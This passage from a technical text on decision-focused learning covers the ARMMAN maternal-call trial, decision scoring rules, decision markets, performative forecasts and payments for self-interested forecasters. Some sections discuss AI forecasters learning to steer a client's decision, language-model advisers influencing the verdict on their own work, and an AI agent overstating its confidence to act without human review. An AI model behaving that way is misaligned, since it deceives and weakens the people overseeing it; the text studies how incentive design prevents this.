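| Model Y | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 | Bina |

A call raises Asha's chance by 0.3 and Bina's by 0.1. Model X's two forecasts for Asha are off by 0.3 and 0.4, but they correctly show that she would benefit more. Model Y's forecasts are never off by more than 0.1, and their average error is about a third of Model X's, but they lead to calling Bina instead.

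Verma and colleagues trained two copies of the same neural network on five weeks of records from 19,944 mothers. They trained the two-stage copy to assign the highest possible probability to the recorded listening, and the decision-focused copy to maximize the engagement that its call lists would have produced. Because the records came from different call lists, they had to estimate that engagement with a statistical method called off-policy evaluation.

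Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, had worked out how to compute the gradient. A strict cut-off after the 300th mother creates the same jumps as the grower's threshold, so they replaced it with a gradual one during training. They also found linear equations linking each index to the predicted probabilities. With these changes, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of mothers, rather than exponentially as under earlier methods. In simulations based partly on ARMMAN's data, two-stage training gave the most accurate predictions but much worse call lists.

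### The trial's results

The trial included 9,000 mothers who had registered between April and June 2022 and had listened to at least one message in the 30 days before the trial began. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of 3,000. One group received no personal calls. The other two groups each received 300 calls a week for six weeks, and the researchers used a different one of the two models to choose whom to call in each group. All three groups continued to receive the automated messages, and the researchers kept tracking them for four weeks after the calls ended.

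To measure the decline in listening, the researchers counted how many fewer mothers were engaged each week than at the start, and added up these shortfalls over the ten weeks. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of engagement. The table shows how much each method reduced this loss and how accurate its predictions were.

| | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of engagement saved, compared with no calls | 560 (31%) | 181 (10%) |
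| p-value, compared with no calls | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Average error of predicted probabilities, all mothers | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average error, mothers who most needed calls | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Logarithmic penalty, all mothers | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Logarithmic penalty, mothers who most needed calls | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Share of the ideal call list correctly chosen | 41% | 22% |

A saving of 560 weeks is about 0.19 weeks per mother in the group, or 0.31 weeks for each of the 1,800 who received a call. The gains were largest among the mothers who listened least.

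The p-values compare each method with no calls, so they do not show that decision-focused training beat two-stage training. The difference between the two methods was 379 weeks, or 0.13 weeks per mother. If that difference is about as uncertain as each method's comparison with no calls, its p-value is roughly 0.13. The result favours decision-focused training but would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

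Verma and colleagues did compare the methods directly on another measure, the change in each mother's listening from the two weeks before her call to the two weeks after. Mothers on the decision-focused list listened to an average of 17 more seconds of each one-minute message after their call, compared with 7 more seconds for mothers on the two-stage list, a statistically significant difference. *Case Study*, an earlier workshop paper by Verma, Mate and colleagues, indicates that the mothers on the decision-focused list mainly stayed on the line longer and answered only slightly more often. But the two lists contained different kinds of mothers. If the decision-focused model tended to choose mothers who had listened unusually little in the previous two weeks, some of them would have started listening more even without a call.

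A footnote to the significance tests in the 2023 paper refers to an erratum in an appendix, but the proceedings version has no appendix. The workshop paper gives the same p-values. In *Decisions and Deployment*, a retrospective on the project, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) repeat the 31 and 10 percent figures without a correction and mistakenly describe the 560 weeks as the decision-focused group's lead over the two-stage group.

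### A second look at the trial

Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* that the original p-values were not guaranteed to be valid. The original tests assumed, as standard tests do, that each mother's result is independent of the others'. But with only 300 calls a week, whether a mother gets one depends on who else is in her group.

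The new analysis compared the mothers each model selected for calls with the mothers in the no-call group whom the same model would have selected. This left out the mothers the model would not have selected, who add only noise. In simulations, it cut the margin of error by about two-thirds.

Over the original ten weeks, the decision-focused calls had an effect of borderline statistical significance, and Boehmer and colleagues could not establish any effect for the two-stage calls. They found stronger effects among mothers called in the early weeks, whom the models had ranked highest. These effects were significant for the decision-focused model with or without adjusting for the mothers' backgrounds, but only with the adjustment for the two-stage model. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only the first week's calls without adjustment, and simulations support its use for the rest.

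This reanalysis strengthens the evidence that the decision-focused calls worked, but it also suggests that some of the two-stage calls did too. The trial made it hard to tell whether either model chose well, because it called 60 percent of the mothers in each treated group, and even a random list that long would have reached most of those who stood to benefit. Boehmer and colleagues explain that the original analysis was too noisy to detect an effect from fewer calls.

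An earlier trial is another reason for caution about the 10 percent. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) tested a two-stage model with 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. Calling the mothers it selected reduced the loss of engagement by 32 percent compared with no calls (p = 0.044), while calling mothers in order of enrolment reduced it by only 5 percent. The model sorted mothers into 40 clusters instead of using a neural network, and the charity called only 20 percent of the group. The trials are too different to compare directly, but two-stage training can clearly do better than it did in 2022.

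Listening more helps only if mothers act on what they hear. The 2026 retrospective describes a later study of 34,453 mothers. Interviewers questioned some of the mothers the decision-focused model had chosen for calls, and similar mothers in a control group who had received no calls, without knowing which group each mother was in.

| | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23% | 28% | 0.098 |
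| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24% | 31% | 0.041 |
| Correct answer about the baby's birth weight | 77% | 84% | 0.008 |

The retrospective describes all three improvements as significant, although the result for iron misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. These were also the best results from a longer questionnaire, and interviewers phoned 3,024 women but completed only 1,554 interviews. The study had no two-stage group, so it is evidence that the calls helped, but not that the researchers' way of training the model did.

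### Worse predictions and better lists

The decision-focused model's predictions for the group as a whole were clearly worse than the two-stage model's, with almost twice the logarithmic penalty. If the penalties are weekly averages in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, a model that gave every outcome a probability of one half would incur a penalty of 0.69, lower than the decision-focused model's 0.79. The charity could not use this model to estimate how many mothers would be listening next month. The retrospective's lesson, that a slightly inaccurate model is worth having if it improves decisions, understates how much accuracy the model lost.

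The decision-focused model was slightly more accurate for the mothers who most needed calls, with an average error of 0.35 against 0.37. This is weaker evidence than the difference in overall accuracy. The researchers had to estimate the true probabilities from each mother's listening during the trial. Each mother received at most one call, so they had little information about her response to calls. They also calculated each model's errors on its own group of mothers, and did not report how uncertain the difference was.

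The models differed most clearly in their rankings. The decision-focused model selected 41 percent of the mothers on the ideal list, and the two-stage model selected 22 percent. Choosing 300 of the 3,000 mothers at random would capture about 10 percent of that list. The decision-focused model's indices also had two separate peaks, one for mothers worth calling and one for the rest, while the two-stage model's had only one. The decision-focused model's predictions exaggerated the distinction that mattered for the decision, as the alarmist's forecasts of frost did.

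Two-stage training was also at a disadvantage because only 3 percent of the weekly changes in the training data followed a call. A model trained to predict every change accurately therefore learns mostly about mothers who received no call, although the ranking depends on how much difference a call would make.

Verma and colleagues expected this disadvantage to shrink with more data, and tested this in a simulation with 100 mothers. Decision-focused training had its largest lead with only two recorded histories per mother, and the lead shrank as the number rose to 200. This seems to conflict with Lan and colleagues' theory, in which more data favours decision-focused learning unless the model is exactly right. But that theory describes smooth problems with fairly large samples, while a call list changes abruptly and two histories per mother is a very small sample. If the simulated network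 was flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, both methods should produce the same lists given enough data.

### When the budget changes

A model trained on decision loss learns what matters for one decision, and that decision may later change. With a budget of 300 calls, training rewards the model for separating the mothers just above 300th place from those just below it. If the charity hires more staff and can make 600 calls, it also needs to know who belongs between 300th and 600th place, which training never rewarded. Two-stage training doesn't use the budget, so its predictions are the same for 300 calls as for 600.

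Verma and colleagues simulated this mismatch, again with 100 mothers. They trained models for budgets of 2 to 80 calls a week, then used all of them with a budget of 20. The models trained for other budgets did up to 6 percent worse than the one trained for 20 calls.

The loss is small, and a mother who benefits greatly from a call should be near the top of the list whatever the budget. But the simulation changed only the number of calls. Using the predictions for a different purpose could cause a larger loss, just as the alarmist's forecasts worked well for the grower but misled users with much lower thresholds.

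The safest response is to retrain the model whenever the budget changes. This is easy for a charity that keeps its records and can retrain it, but harder for someone who buys predictions from a supplier. Such a buyer may prefer a model trained for accuracy, even if it leads to somewhat worse decisions at first.

### Training for accuracy and decisions together

Another response is to keep accuracy in the training objective. One reason, given in *DFF* (2025), is that when data is scarce, decision loss can pull predictions away from their physical meaning, so a predicted travel time may no longer be realistic. The paper proposes fine-tuning an existing predictive model on decision loss.

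The simplest mixed objective adds the prediction loss and the decision loss with fixed weights. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) shows why those weights are hard to choose. During training on a budget-allocation problem, the gradient of the prediction loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as that of the decision loss, and the two gradients often pointed in conflicting directions.

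Suppose the prediction gradient has length 100, the decision gradient has length 1, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. If training adds them, the prediction gradient determines almost the whole step. Its component opposite the decision gradient has length 50, compared with the decision gradient's length of 1, so the step reduces the prediction error but makes the decisions worse. Even with 90 percent of the weight on decision loss, the prediction gradient would dominate.

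Jeon and colleagues instead scale both gradients to length 1 before adding them. The sum points halfway between the two, at 60 degrees to each, so a small enough step in that direction reduces both losses. They then set the step's length to the geometric mean of the original lengths, which here is √(100 × 1) = 10.

They tested two versions. One always gives the two directions equal weight, and Jeon and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, it settles at a point where no small adjustment would reduce both losses at once. The other starts in almost the same way but multiplies the prediction direction by

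α = 1 / (1 + e^(t − c)),

where t counts the passes through the training data and c is the pass at which α falls to one half. Five passes later, α is below 0.01, and training follows decision loss almost alone. On three problems, including portfolio selection, the approach led to better decisions than the methods they compared it with, and training was more stable.

When α fades, accuracy helps early in training, when decision loss is often too flat to give much guidance. Later, the predictions can drift from the truth as long as the decisions improve. Someone who also wants to read the predictions, or expects the decision to change, has more reason to choose the version that keeps accuracy in the objective throughout training.

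## Paying an expert by the result of the recommended action

A grower's actions don't affect whether frost comes, so anyone can check a frost forecast the next morning. Advice about business, medicine or policy is often harder to check, because the action changes the outcome. A company that builds a solar plant never learns what a wind farm would have earned. Similarly, the charity ARMMAN never saw how much a mother would have listened if it had made the opposite choice about calling her.

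An expert who advises a client on which action to take has to predict the result of each, but the client can test only the prediction for the action they take. If the client rewards accuracy, the expert has a reason to steer them towards the action whose result is easiest to predict.

Suppose the grower asks an expert to recommend an action and to predict whether the crop will survive the night. The grower follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to the *quadratic score*, which is twice the probability the expert gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. For a yes-or-no event this equals 1 minus twice the Brier penalty, so higher is better. If the risk of frost is 0.1, the grower should do nothing, because protection costs 20 and the expected loss without it is only 10. An expert who recommends doing nothing and predicts honestly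 has an expected score of 0.82. But a protected crop always survives, so an expert who recommends protection and gives survival a probability of 1 is sure to score 1. The expert therefore recommends protection.

A payment like this, which depends on the expert's report and on the outcome of the recommended action, is a *decision scoring rule*. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give an example of such a rule failing badly. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the best action leads to each equally often. An expert who recommends that action and honestly gives each outcome a probability of 1/4 scores 2/4 − 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. Another action always leads to the same bad outcome, and an expert who recommends it and predicts that outcome scores 2 − 1 = 1. Both predictions are honest and perfectly calibrated, but the expert earns four times as much for the bad recommendation.

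Asking the expert for predictions about every action and leaving the choice to the client doesn't ensure honesty. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who first analysed the problem in 2010, considered a client choosing between an action that succeeds with probability 0.5 and one that succeeds with probability 0.25. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) works through the example with the logarithmic score. If the expert is honest, the client takes the better action and the expert's expected score is −0.69. If the expert says 0.2 for the better action, the client takes the other one, so the false prediction is never tested and the expert's expected score rises to −0.56.

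Othman and Sandholm proved that no score can strictly reward honesty about every action if the client uses the report to choose an action without any randomness. They also proved that a score that treats all outcomes alike, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, cannot guarantee that a client who picks the action that looks best in the report gets the one that is actually best.

### Decision markets

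The same problem affects a proposal for making decisions with the help of many experts. In a prediction market, traders take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns the amount by which their revision improved the forecast's score. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 1999 that an organisation could run one such market for each action it was considering. In this arrangement, called a *decision market*, the organisation would take the action with the best forecast, pay the traders in that market and cancel the other markets.

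*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could gain by lying when a company pays only for forecasts about the project it chooses. In the example, the company's markets give a solar plant a 2/3 chance of making a profit and a wind farm a 2/5 chance. A trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, so the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The trader then expects to earn 2/9 for improving the solar forecast, and the company has a project with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of one with a 2/5 chance.

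### Choosing at random

The lie works because the company never tests the forecast for wind. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, remove the incentive to lie by giving every action some chance of being chosen and adjusting the score for that chance. If the client takes action a with probability φ(a), the expert's prediction for a is scored with that probability, and the score is divided by φ(a). The two factors cancel, so the expert expects the same reward as if the client had tried every action and scored every prediction.

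Suppose the company chooses the more promising project with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The solar correction is now worth 2/9, or about 0.22, on average, whichever project looks better. The false claim about wind would reduce the trader's expected score by 0.32, so the trader does better by leaving that forecast unchanged.

Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant is unlikely to grade, unless every question has some chance of being graded and the less likely ones carry more weight.

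Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can't be strictly proper unless every action has some chance of being chosen. With a single expert, strict properness is possible even if the decision rule excludes some actions after certain reports, but they show that such reports are too rare for this to be of much practical use.

Choosing at random has two drawbacks. First, the company sometimes has to build the worse project, which matters little when the chances are 2/5 and 1/3 but could be disastrous if one option would bankrupt it. Second, the promise to choose at random may not be credible. Once the forecasts show that an action is terrible, the company has a strong reason to break its promise, and an expert who expects this can go back to steering the decision.

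A client can reduce the risk by making bad actions very unlikely, but the payments then become more extreme. If the client takes an action that had a probability of 0.001, the expert's score is multiplied by 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the client's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Hudson adds that, in machine learning, tiny probabilities require huge amounts of training data, because the actions that would correct the model's mistakes rarely occur in training.

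Even with random choice, these rules reward honesty only one prediction at a time. A trader who expects to trade again might mislead the others first and profit from correcting them later, as can also happen in ordinary prediction markets.

### A share in the result

A client who wants to avoid bad actions can ask only which action is best, instead of trying to learn about all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the company offer an expert a percentage of the profit from the project they recommend. The expert then earns most by recommending the project with the highest expected profit, and the company can follow the advice every time. Paying a share of the profit also corrects the advice to the grower. Suppose a crop that survives is worth 100 and protecting it yields 80. When the risk of frost is 0.1, doing nothing yields 90 on average, so an expert with a share recommends doing nothing.

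A fixed percentage rewards a good recommendation but not a good prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer show how to reward an honest estimate of the recommended action's average payoff as well. Write m for the expert's estimate and y for the payoff the client actually receives. If average payoffs are always positive, the simplest such rule is

s = m·y − m²/2.

If the recommended action's true average payoff is μ, the expert's expected score is

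mμ − m²/2 = μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2.

The term μ²/2 increases with the action's average payoff μ, so the expert wants to recommend the action with the highest average. The term (m − μ)²/2 penalizes the expert for reporting an average m that differs from μ. If one action has an average payoff of 3 and another has an average payoff of 5, an expert who reports accurately expects a payment of 4.5 for recommending the first and 12.5 for recommending the second.

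| Average payoff of the recommended action | Expert's estimate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 |

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives the same rule multiplied by two. When there are only two outcomes, worth 1 and 0, this doubled rule becomes the one Othman and Sandholm found for a client who always picks the action most likely to succeed.

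Oesterheld and Conitzer explain the rule as a sale of shares in the client's project, each of which pays out y. The price starts at zero and rises as the expert buys more, so m shares cost m²/2 in total. An expert who recommends the better action expects each share to pay 5 and keeps buying until the price reaches 5. The five shares cost 12.5 and pay 25 on average, for an expected profit of 12.5. With the other action, the expert would stop at three shares and expect a profit of 4.5. The client can therefore infer from the number of shares bought what the expert thinks the project is worth. Every rule that favours the best recommendation works similarly, though the price may rise on a different schedule and the expert may be given some shares at the start.

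The rule fails if average payoffs can be negative. An expert who recommends an action with an average payoff of −5 and reports that average honestly expects to score 12.5, the same as for an action that gains 5 on average. In terms of shares, the expert would hold −5 shares, which traders call *short-selling*, and would profit from the client's losses. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule that favours the best recommendation can let the expert profit this way. The client can fix the rule by adding a constant to all payoffs so that none is negative.

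### What the client gives up

The shares reveal only the average payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every decision scoring rule that always favours the best recommendation has this limit. Apart from technical exceptions, if two forecasts of the recommended action's outcomes imply the same average payoff, and that average is correct, they earn the expert the same expected score.

A rule that gives experts an incentive to recommend the best action must pay an honest expert the same for a predictable action as for a risky one with the same average payoff. Suppose it paid more for the predictable action. If the risky action became very slightly better, it would be the right recommendation, but the expert would still earn more by recommending the predictable one.

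The rule therefore can't penalise false descriptions that get the average right. The expected score for any fixed report is linear in the true probabilities and can never exceed the score for an honest report. Among distributions with the same average payoff, the honest score is constant, and the fixed report's expected score equals it when the report is true. If the fixed report's expected score varied among these distributions, it would rise above the honest score in one direction, so it must be constant too.

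Suppose one investment always pays 5 and another is equally likely to pay 0 or 10. An expert who is paid by the result and recommends the second earns the same whether they describe it truthfully or call it perfectly safe. The payment therefore gives the expert no incentive to describe the risk accurately, even if the client needs that information to decide how much cash to keep in reserve.

Paying for usefulness therefore gets the client the best action the expert knows of and an honest estimate of its average payoff, without any need for random choices. It doesn't reward honesty about how risky that action is, which outcomes it is likely to lead to, or how the rejected actions would have turned out. The expert has no reason to lie about these things, as long as the lie doesn't affect the recommendation, but a client can't rely on the answers.

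The loss is smaller in some cases. If only two outcomes are possible and their payoffs differ, the average payoff determines the probability of each, so the client learns the whole distribution for the recommended action. The client can also use the Brier score to reward predictions of evidence that the client will see privately before acting, because the recommendation can't change that evidence.

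*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a client can reward accuracy about the recommended action if no two actions have nearly equal average payoffs. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1 and the average payoffs of any two actions differ by more than a known amount Δ. The client pays the expert the realised payoff plus Δ times a strictly proper score that also ranges from 0 to 1. The extra payment cannot exceed Δ, so it can't make up for recommending a worse action, but it still rewards an honest forecast for the recommended action.

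Suppose the best action leads equally often to outcomes worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, while another always leads to the outcome worth 1/3. Their average payoffs differ by about 0.17. With the quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest expert scores 0.625 for the best action and 1 for the predictable one. If the client gives this score a weight of 0.1, the expert expects a payment of 0.56 for recommending the best action and 0.43 for the other. With a weight of 0.5, the expert expects 0.81 and 0.83, and so recommends the wrong action. The client therefore needs to know the gap, or at least not overestimate it by too much. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this may be realistic for high-risk, high-reward choices such as a dangerous operation.

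### Several experts

The limits carry over to groups of experts when any of them might hold information that changes the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the client still can't strictly reward experts for predicting anything about the recommended action except its average payoff. They also prove that the client can't let any expert profit from the project's failure. Ordinary prediction markets let traders bet against an event, so the client can't use their design unchanged.

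Prediction markets also pay nothing, on average, to traders who agree with the current forecast, but decision scoring rules can't do this in general. If two pieces of evidence imply the same average payoff for the final decision, the expert must expect the same reward for reporting either one, even if only one changed the client's mind. Experts with nothing useful to add can therefore expect a reward. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the number of shares in advance according to how valuable each expert's information is likely to be, which also gives experts a reason to acquire useful information.

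The limits don't apply if other experts have already settled the decision. Suppose one expert knows for certain which action is best and the client always follows that expert's advice. The client can then pay a second expert by the Brier score for predicting the action's result, because the second expert can't change the choice.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes to remove the reward for steering by making forecasters compete. Each receives their own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If one of two forecasters steers the client towards a more predictable action, both scores tend to rise by the same amount. The forecaster then gains nothing from the choice itself and can earn a positive payment only by predicting the outcome more accurately than the other forecaster.

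This design lets the client use an ordinary accuracy score, so the client doesn't have to put a value on every outcome before hiring anyone. Hudson considers that requirement a serious weakness of paying by results, because people struggle to write down everything they care about. An outcome might also change what the client wants, or prevent the client from reporting it honestly.

The main theorem applies to an "optimistic" client, who believes the most favourable forecast for each action and picks the action that looks best. If there are at least two forecasters and all know the true probabilities, in every equilibrium the client takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about that action. An equilibrium is a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own.

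The two actions have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. If two forecasters both say 0.2 for the better action, the client takes the other one and both receive zero. If either said 0.5 instead, the client would believe the higher number and take the better action, and the honest forecaster would beat the other by an average of 0.22 on the logarithmic score. Exaggeration also fails, because if both say 0.9 for the worse action, either could switch to 0.25 without changing the client's choice and win on accuracy.

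Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all forecasters, actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores achieve this result. With two forecasters, the client can average their forecasts instead of being optimistic, which works for most sensible preferences.

The forecasters still have little reason to be honest about rejected actions. A client who wants honest forecasts about them can choose at random, but only among actions they would be willing to take. Unlike under the scheme of Chen and colleagues, the client never has to risk a disaster.

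Hudson's result depends heavily on the assumption that all forecasters know the truth. The same assumption explains how Hudson avoids the limits on groups of experts, which apply when each expert might know something the others don't. When forecasters have unequal knowledge, one of them can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose an optimistic manager is choosing between two software developers. One forecaster knows that Alice has a 70 percent chance of finishing on time and Bob has an 80 percent chance. The other agrees about Bob but sincerely gives Alice only 50 percent. If both are honest, the manager hires Bob and the forecasters tie. If the better-informed forecaster says 81 percent for Alice, the manager hires her instead. The exaggeration adds 0.012 to that forecaster's expected Brier penalty, but the rival's mistake adds 0.04 to theirs. The better-informed forecaster therefore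 wins by 0.028 on average, even though the manager has hired the developer less likely to finish on time. Hudson lists unequal information as a subject for further work.

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated client was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts. The training algorithm let the model learn from how its predictions affected the client's choice, which made steering that choice as easy as possible to learn.

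Models trained on accuracy alone became the most accurate about the action the client chose. But their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early improvement, and the client's payoff stopped rising. With zero-sum training, both kept improving. The model competed against an identical copy of itself in one version, and in another against a slightly different prediction, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network.

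A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between differing predictions removed the habit faster and more completely than training in which predictions couldn't affect the client's choice. Competition between identical predictions worked about as well as that training. The results held up under several changes to the set-up, but Hudson acknowledges they come from a toy environment. The differing predictions also came from the same model, so the experiment didn't test competition between forecasters with different sources of information.

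### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far, the forecast has affected the outcome only through the client's choice. A published forecast can also influence the public. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*.

Suppose that publishing a probability r that a bank will fail leads some depositors to withdraw their money, so that the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6r. The only correct forecast is then 0.5. But the expected Brier penalty is 0.2 + 0.2r(1 − r), which is highest at 0.5, so the forecaster scores better on average by announcing that the bank is certain to fail or certain to survive.

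In other cases, there may be several correct forecasts. If depositors react more abruptly, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.98 might both turn out to be correct. The expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for the 0.3 forecast and 0.02 for the 0.98 forecast, so a forecaster paid for accuracy would choose 0.98, and the bank would almost certainly fail. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes to remove this choice by having the forecaster report a set of answers, defined so that there is always exactly one correct set.

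There may also be no correct forecast. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them. A forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, and cases surge. The government's response makes either forecast wrong. The forecaster can solve this by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both are correct whatever the government decides.

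Conditional forecasts work if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how people respond, this is also the only case in which a correct forecast is sure to exist. Hudson gives an example of how the condition can fail. Someone deciding where to have lunch asks for a forecast for each restaurant but doesn't say what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy the food might lead them to order something cheap, so the forecast would affect the outcome through their order as well as their choice of restaurant.

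Conditional forecasts make it possible to be right, but a forecaster can still gain by steering people's choices. Drivers may avoid a road because of a false forecast of a terrible traffic jam, and the forecaster then earns a good score for predicting traffic on a quieter road. If people can respond to forecasts in any way, an ordinary proper score can even reward a false forecast for the action they take. Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.1 on the quiet road and 0.5 on the main road, and drivers take the quiet road only if the forecast chance of a jam there is above 0.15. An honest forecaster sends them to the main road and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who says 0.2 for the quiet road sends them there and reduces the expected penalty to 0.10. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores fail in this way unless there are limits on how forecasts affect actions.

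They offer another solution for actions that the client can repeat. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (p − r)², and steering pays because some actions have a smaller p(1 − p) than others. The client can estimate that part from the data and remove it. If an event happens in a fraction p̂ of n cases after the same action, the penalty becomes

(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

For example, if 3 of 10 patients recover after a treatment and the expert forecast a 0.4 chance of recovery, the penalty is 0.01 − 0.023 = −0.013. A single penalty can be negative by luck, but the average is exactly (p − r)², the squared difference between the true chance of recovery and the forecast. An honest expert therefore expects a penalty of zero whichever treatment the doctors choose.

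This method removes the reward for choosing predictable actions but doesn't add one for choosing good actions, and an expert still loses no pay by lying about an action that nobody takes. The method also needs at least two outcomes of the same action, so it suits a treatment given to many patients better than a decision to build one power plant.

### Who measures the result

Paying by results also requires a measure of the result that the expert can't influence. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) examines marketplaces where language models give paid advice and may also judge how it turned out. For example, a company moving its computer systems might ask one model to read the bids, choose a contractor, decide whether the work succeeded and set the payment. A persuasive bid could then influence both the choice of contractor and the verdict on the work. Della Penna argues that advice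 should affect the decision but not the evidence used to pay the adviser, and that this evidence should come from sources such as hidden tests or later audits.

How much influence over the evaluation a client can tolerate from an adviser depends on three quantities. Let γ be the least the adviser expects to lose by being dishonest when the evaluation is independent, L the most the payment can vary with the verdict, and ε the most the adviser's report can change the probability of any verdict. The influence can weaken the adviser's incentive to be honest by up to 2Lε, half from manipulating the verdict and half from telling a biased evaluator what they favour. Honesty is therefore still the adviser's best choice if 2Lε is less than γ.

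Suppose the payment can vary by 100 and the adviser would lose 10 by being dishonest. If ε is 0.03, the incentive to be honest falls by up to 6, leaving at least 4. If ε is 0.06, it falls by up to 12, and the adviser may do better by being dishonest. Doubling the payment doesn't help, because it doubles both the incentive to be honest and the gain from influencing the verdict. Higher pay can, however, outweigh a fixed private stake in which action the client takes.

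## Forecasters who gain from the decision

An adviser who earns a commission whenever the grower protects the crop has a reason to exaggerate the risk of frost. A manager forecasting demand for their own division's product and a hiring committee member with a favourite candidate have similar stakes. Each may give a *slanted forecast*, which misstates or withholds what they know in order to steer the decision.

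Clients often need forecasts from people who gain from the decision, because those who know most about a project tend to be the ones working on it. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier looks for payments that keep these forecasters honest. In the main example, a company's strategy chief asks the head of a division how likely a new product is to sell well. The chief will fund development if the probability is high enough, and the funding will give the division head more influence.

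### Cancelling a private stake

In Boutilier's model, the expert receives a payment for accuracy plus a private benefit that depends on the client's decision. Suppose the grower pays the adviser a fixed fee minus 100 times the Brier penalty, and a supplier pays the adviser 1 for each night the grower protects the crop. Assume for this section that the grower also protects when the forecast is exactly 0.2, where both actions cost the same.

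An adviser who believes the risk is 0.15 but reports 0.2 loses 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 in accuracy pay and earns a commission of 1. The adviser gains by exaggerating whenever the believed risk is between 0.1 and 0.2. If the true risk is just above 0.1, the grower then spends 20 to avoid an expected loss of about 10.

The client can correct for this by deducting the expert's private benefit from the payment. If the grower subtracts 1 on every night of protection, the deduction cancels the commission and leaves only the strictly proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty the best policy is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the client's decision.

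The grower can use this scheme while keeping the threshold secret. The grower only has to announce the score and promise to deduct the adviser's benefit from whichever action follows, as long as the adviser can check afterwards which action that was. Secrecy without the deduction is less effective, because an adviser who has to guess the threshold may still gain from exaggerating, though less than one who knows it.

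The fixed fee also has to be large enough for the adviser to take part. An adviser who expects the grower to protect the crop anyway can stay silent and still collect the commission, so an honest forecast has to earn the adviser at least as much. Boutilier concludes that compensation suits experts whose stake is small compared with the client's, or whose interests mostly match the client's.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the client knows how much the expert gains from each decision. Suppose the grower knows only that the commission is between 0.75 and 1.25, and deducts 1. The adviser still gains up to 0.25 by overstating the probability if the commission is above 1, or by understating it if the commission is below 1. The adviser then misreports only beliefs between 0.15 and 0.25, and a misreport costs the grower at most 5 a night.

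Boutilier proves a general version of this. If the client knows each benefit to within a range of width δ, and always deducts the same point in that range, such as the midpoint, the expert can gain at most δ by misreporting. The client's loss stays small because the expert's incentive to misreport is greatest near the threshold, where the client is almost indifferent between the two actions. For the same reason, the accuracy score needs strong curvature only near the threshold, as in the tailored scores of Buja and colleagues.

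The deduction is harder to calculate with several experts, because in a prediction market a later expert can change the decision that an earlier one was counting on. But Boutilier also cites work by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea in which an attempt to manipulate a prediction market makes it more accurate, because the attempt gives other traders a reason to join in.

### Raising the bar for approval

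A client may be unable to charge the expert for a favourable decision. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) ask what such a client can achieve by changing only the decision rule. Their main application is an AI agent that asks for permission to act without human review, but the model also applies to a start-up seeking money from an investment fund.

Suppose a successful project earns the fund 40 and a failed one loses it 60. The fund breaks even at a success probability of 0.6 and should approve any project with a higher probability. Each applicant knows their project's success probability p and reports r. Misreporting worsens their expected Brier score by (r − p)², and approval is worth 0.09 to them on the same scale.

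Since 0.3² = 0.09, applicants are willing to overstate their chances by up to 0.3 to win approval. If the fund approves every report of 0.6 or more, applicants with a true probability between 0.3 and 0.6 will report 0.6. If it raises the threshold to 0.9, only those with a true probability of 0.6 or more will report enough to be approved. The table assumes true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

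| Lowest report the fund approves | True probabilities that get approval | Success rate of projects reported at the bar | Fund's average gain per application |
|---|---|---|---|
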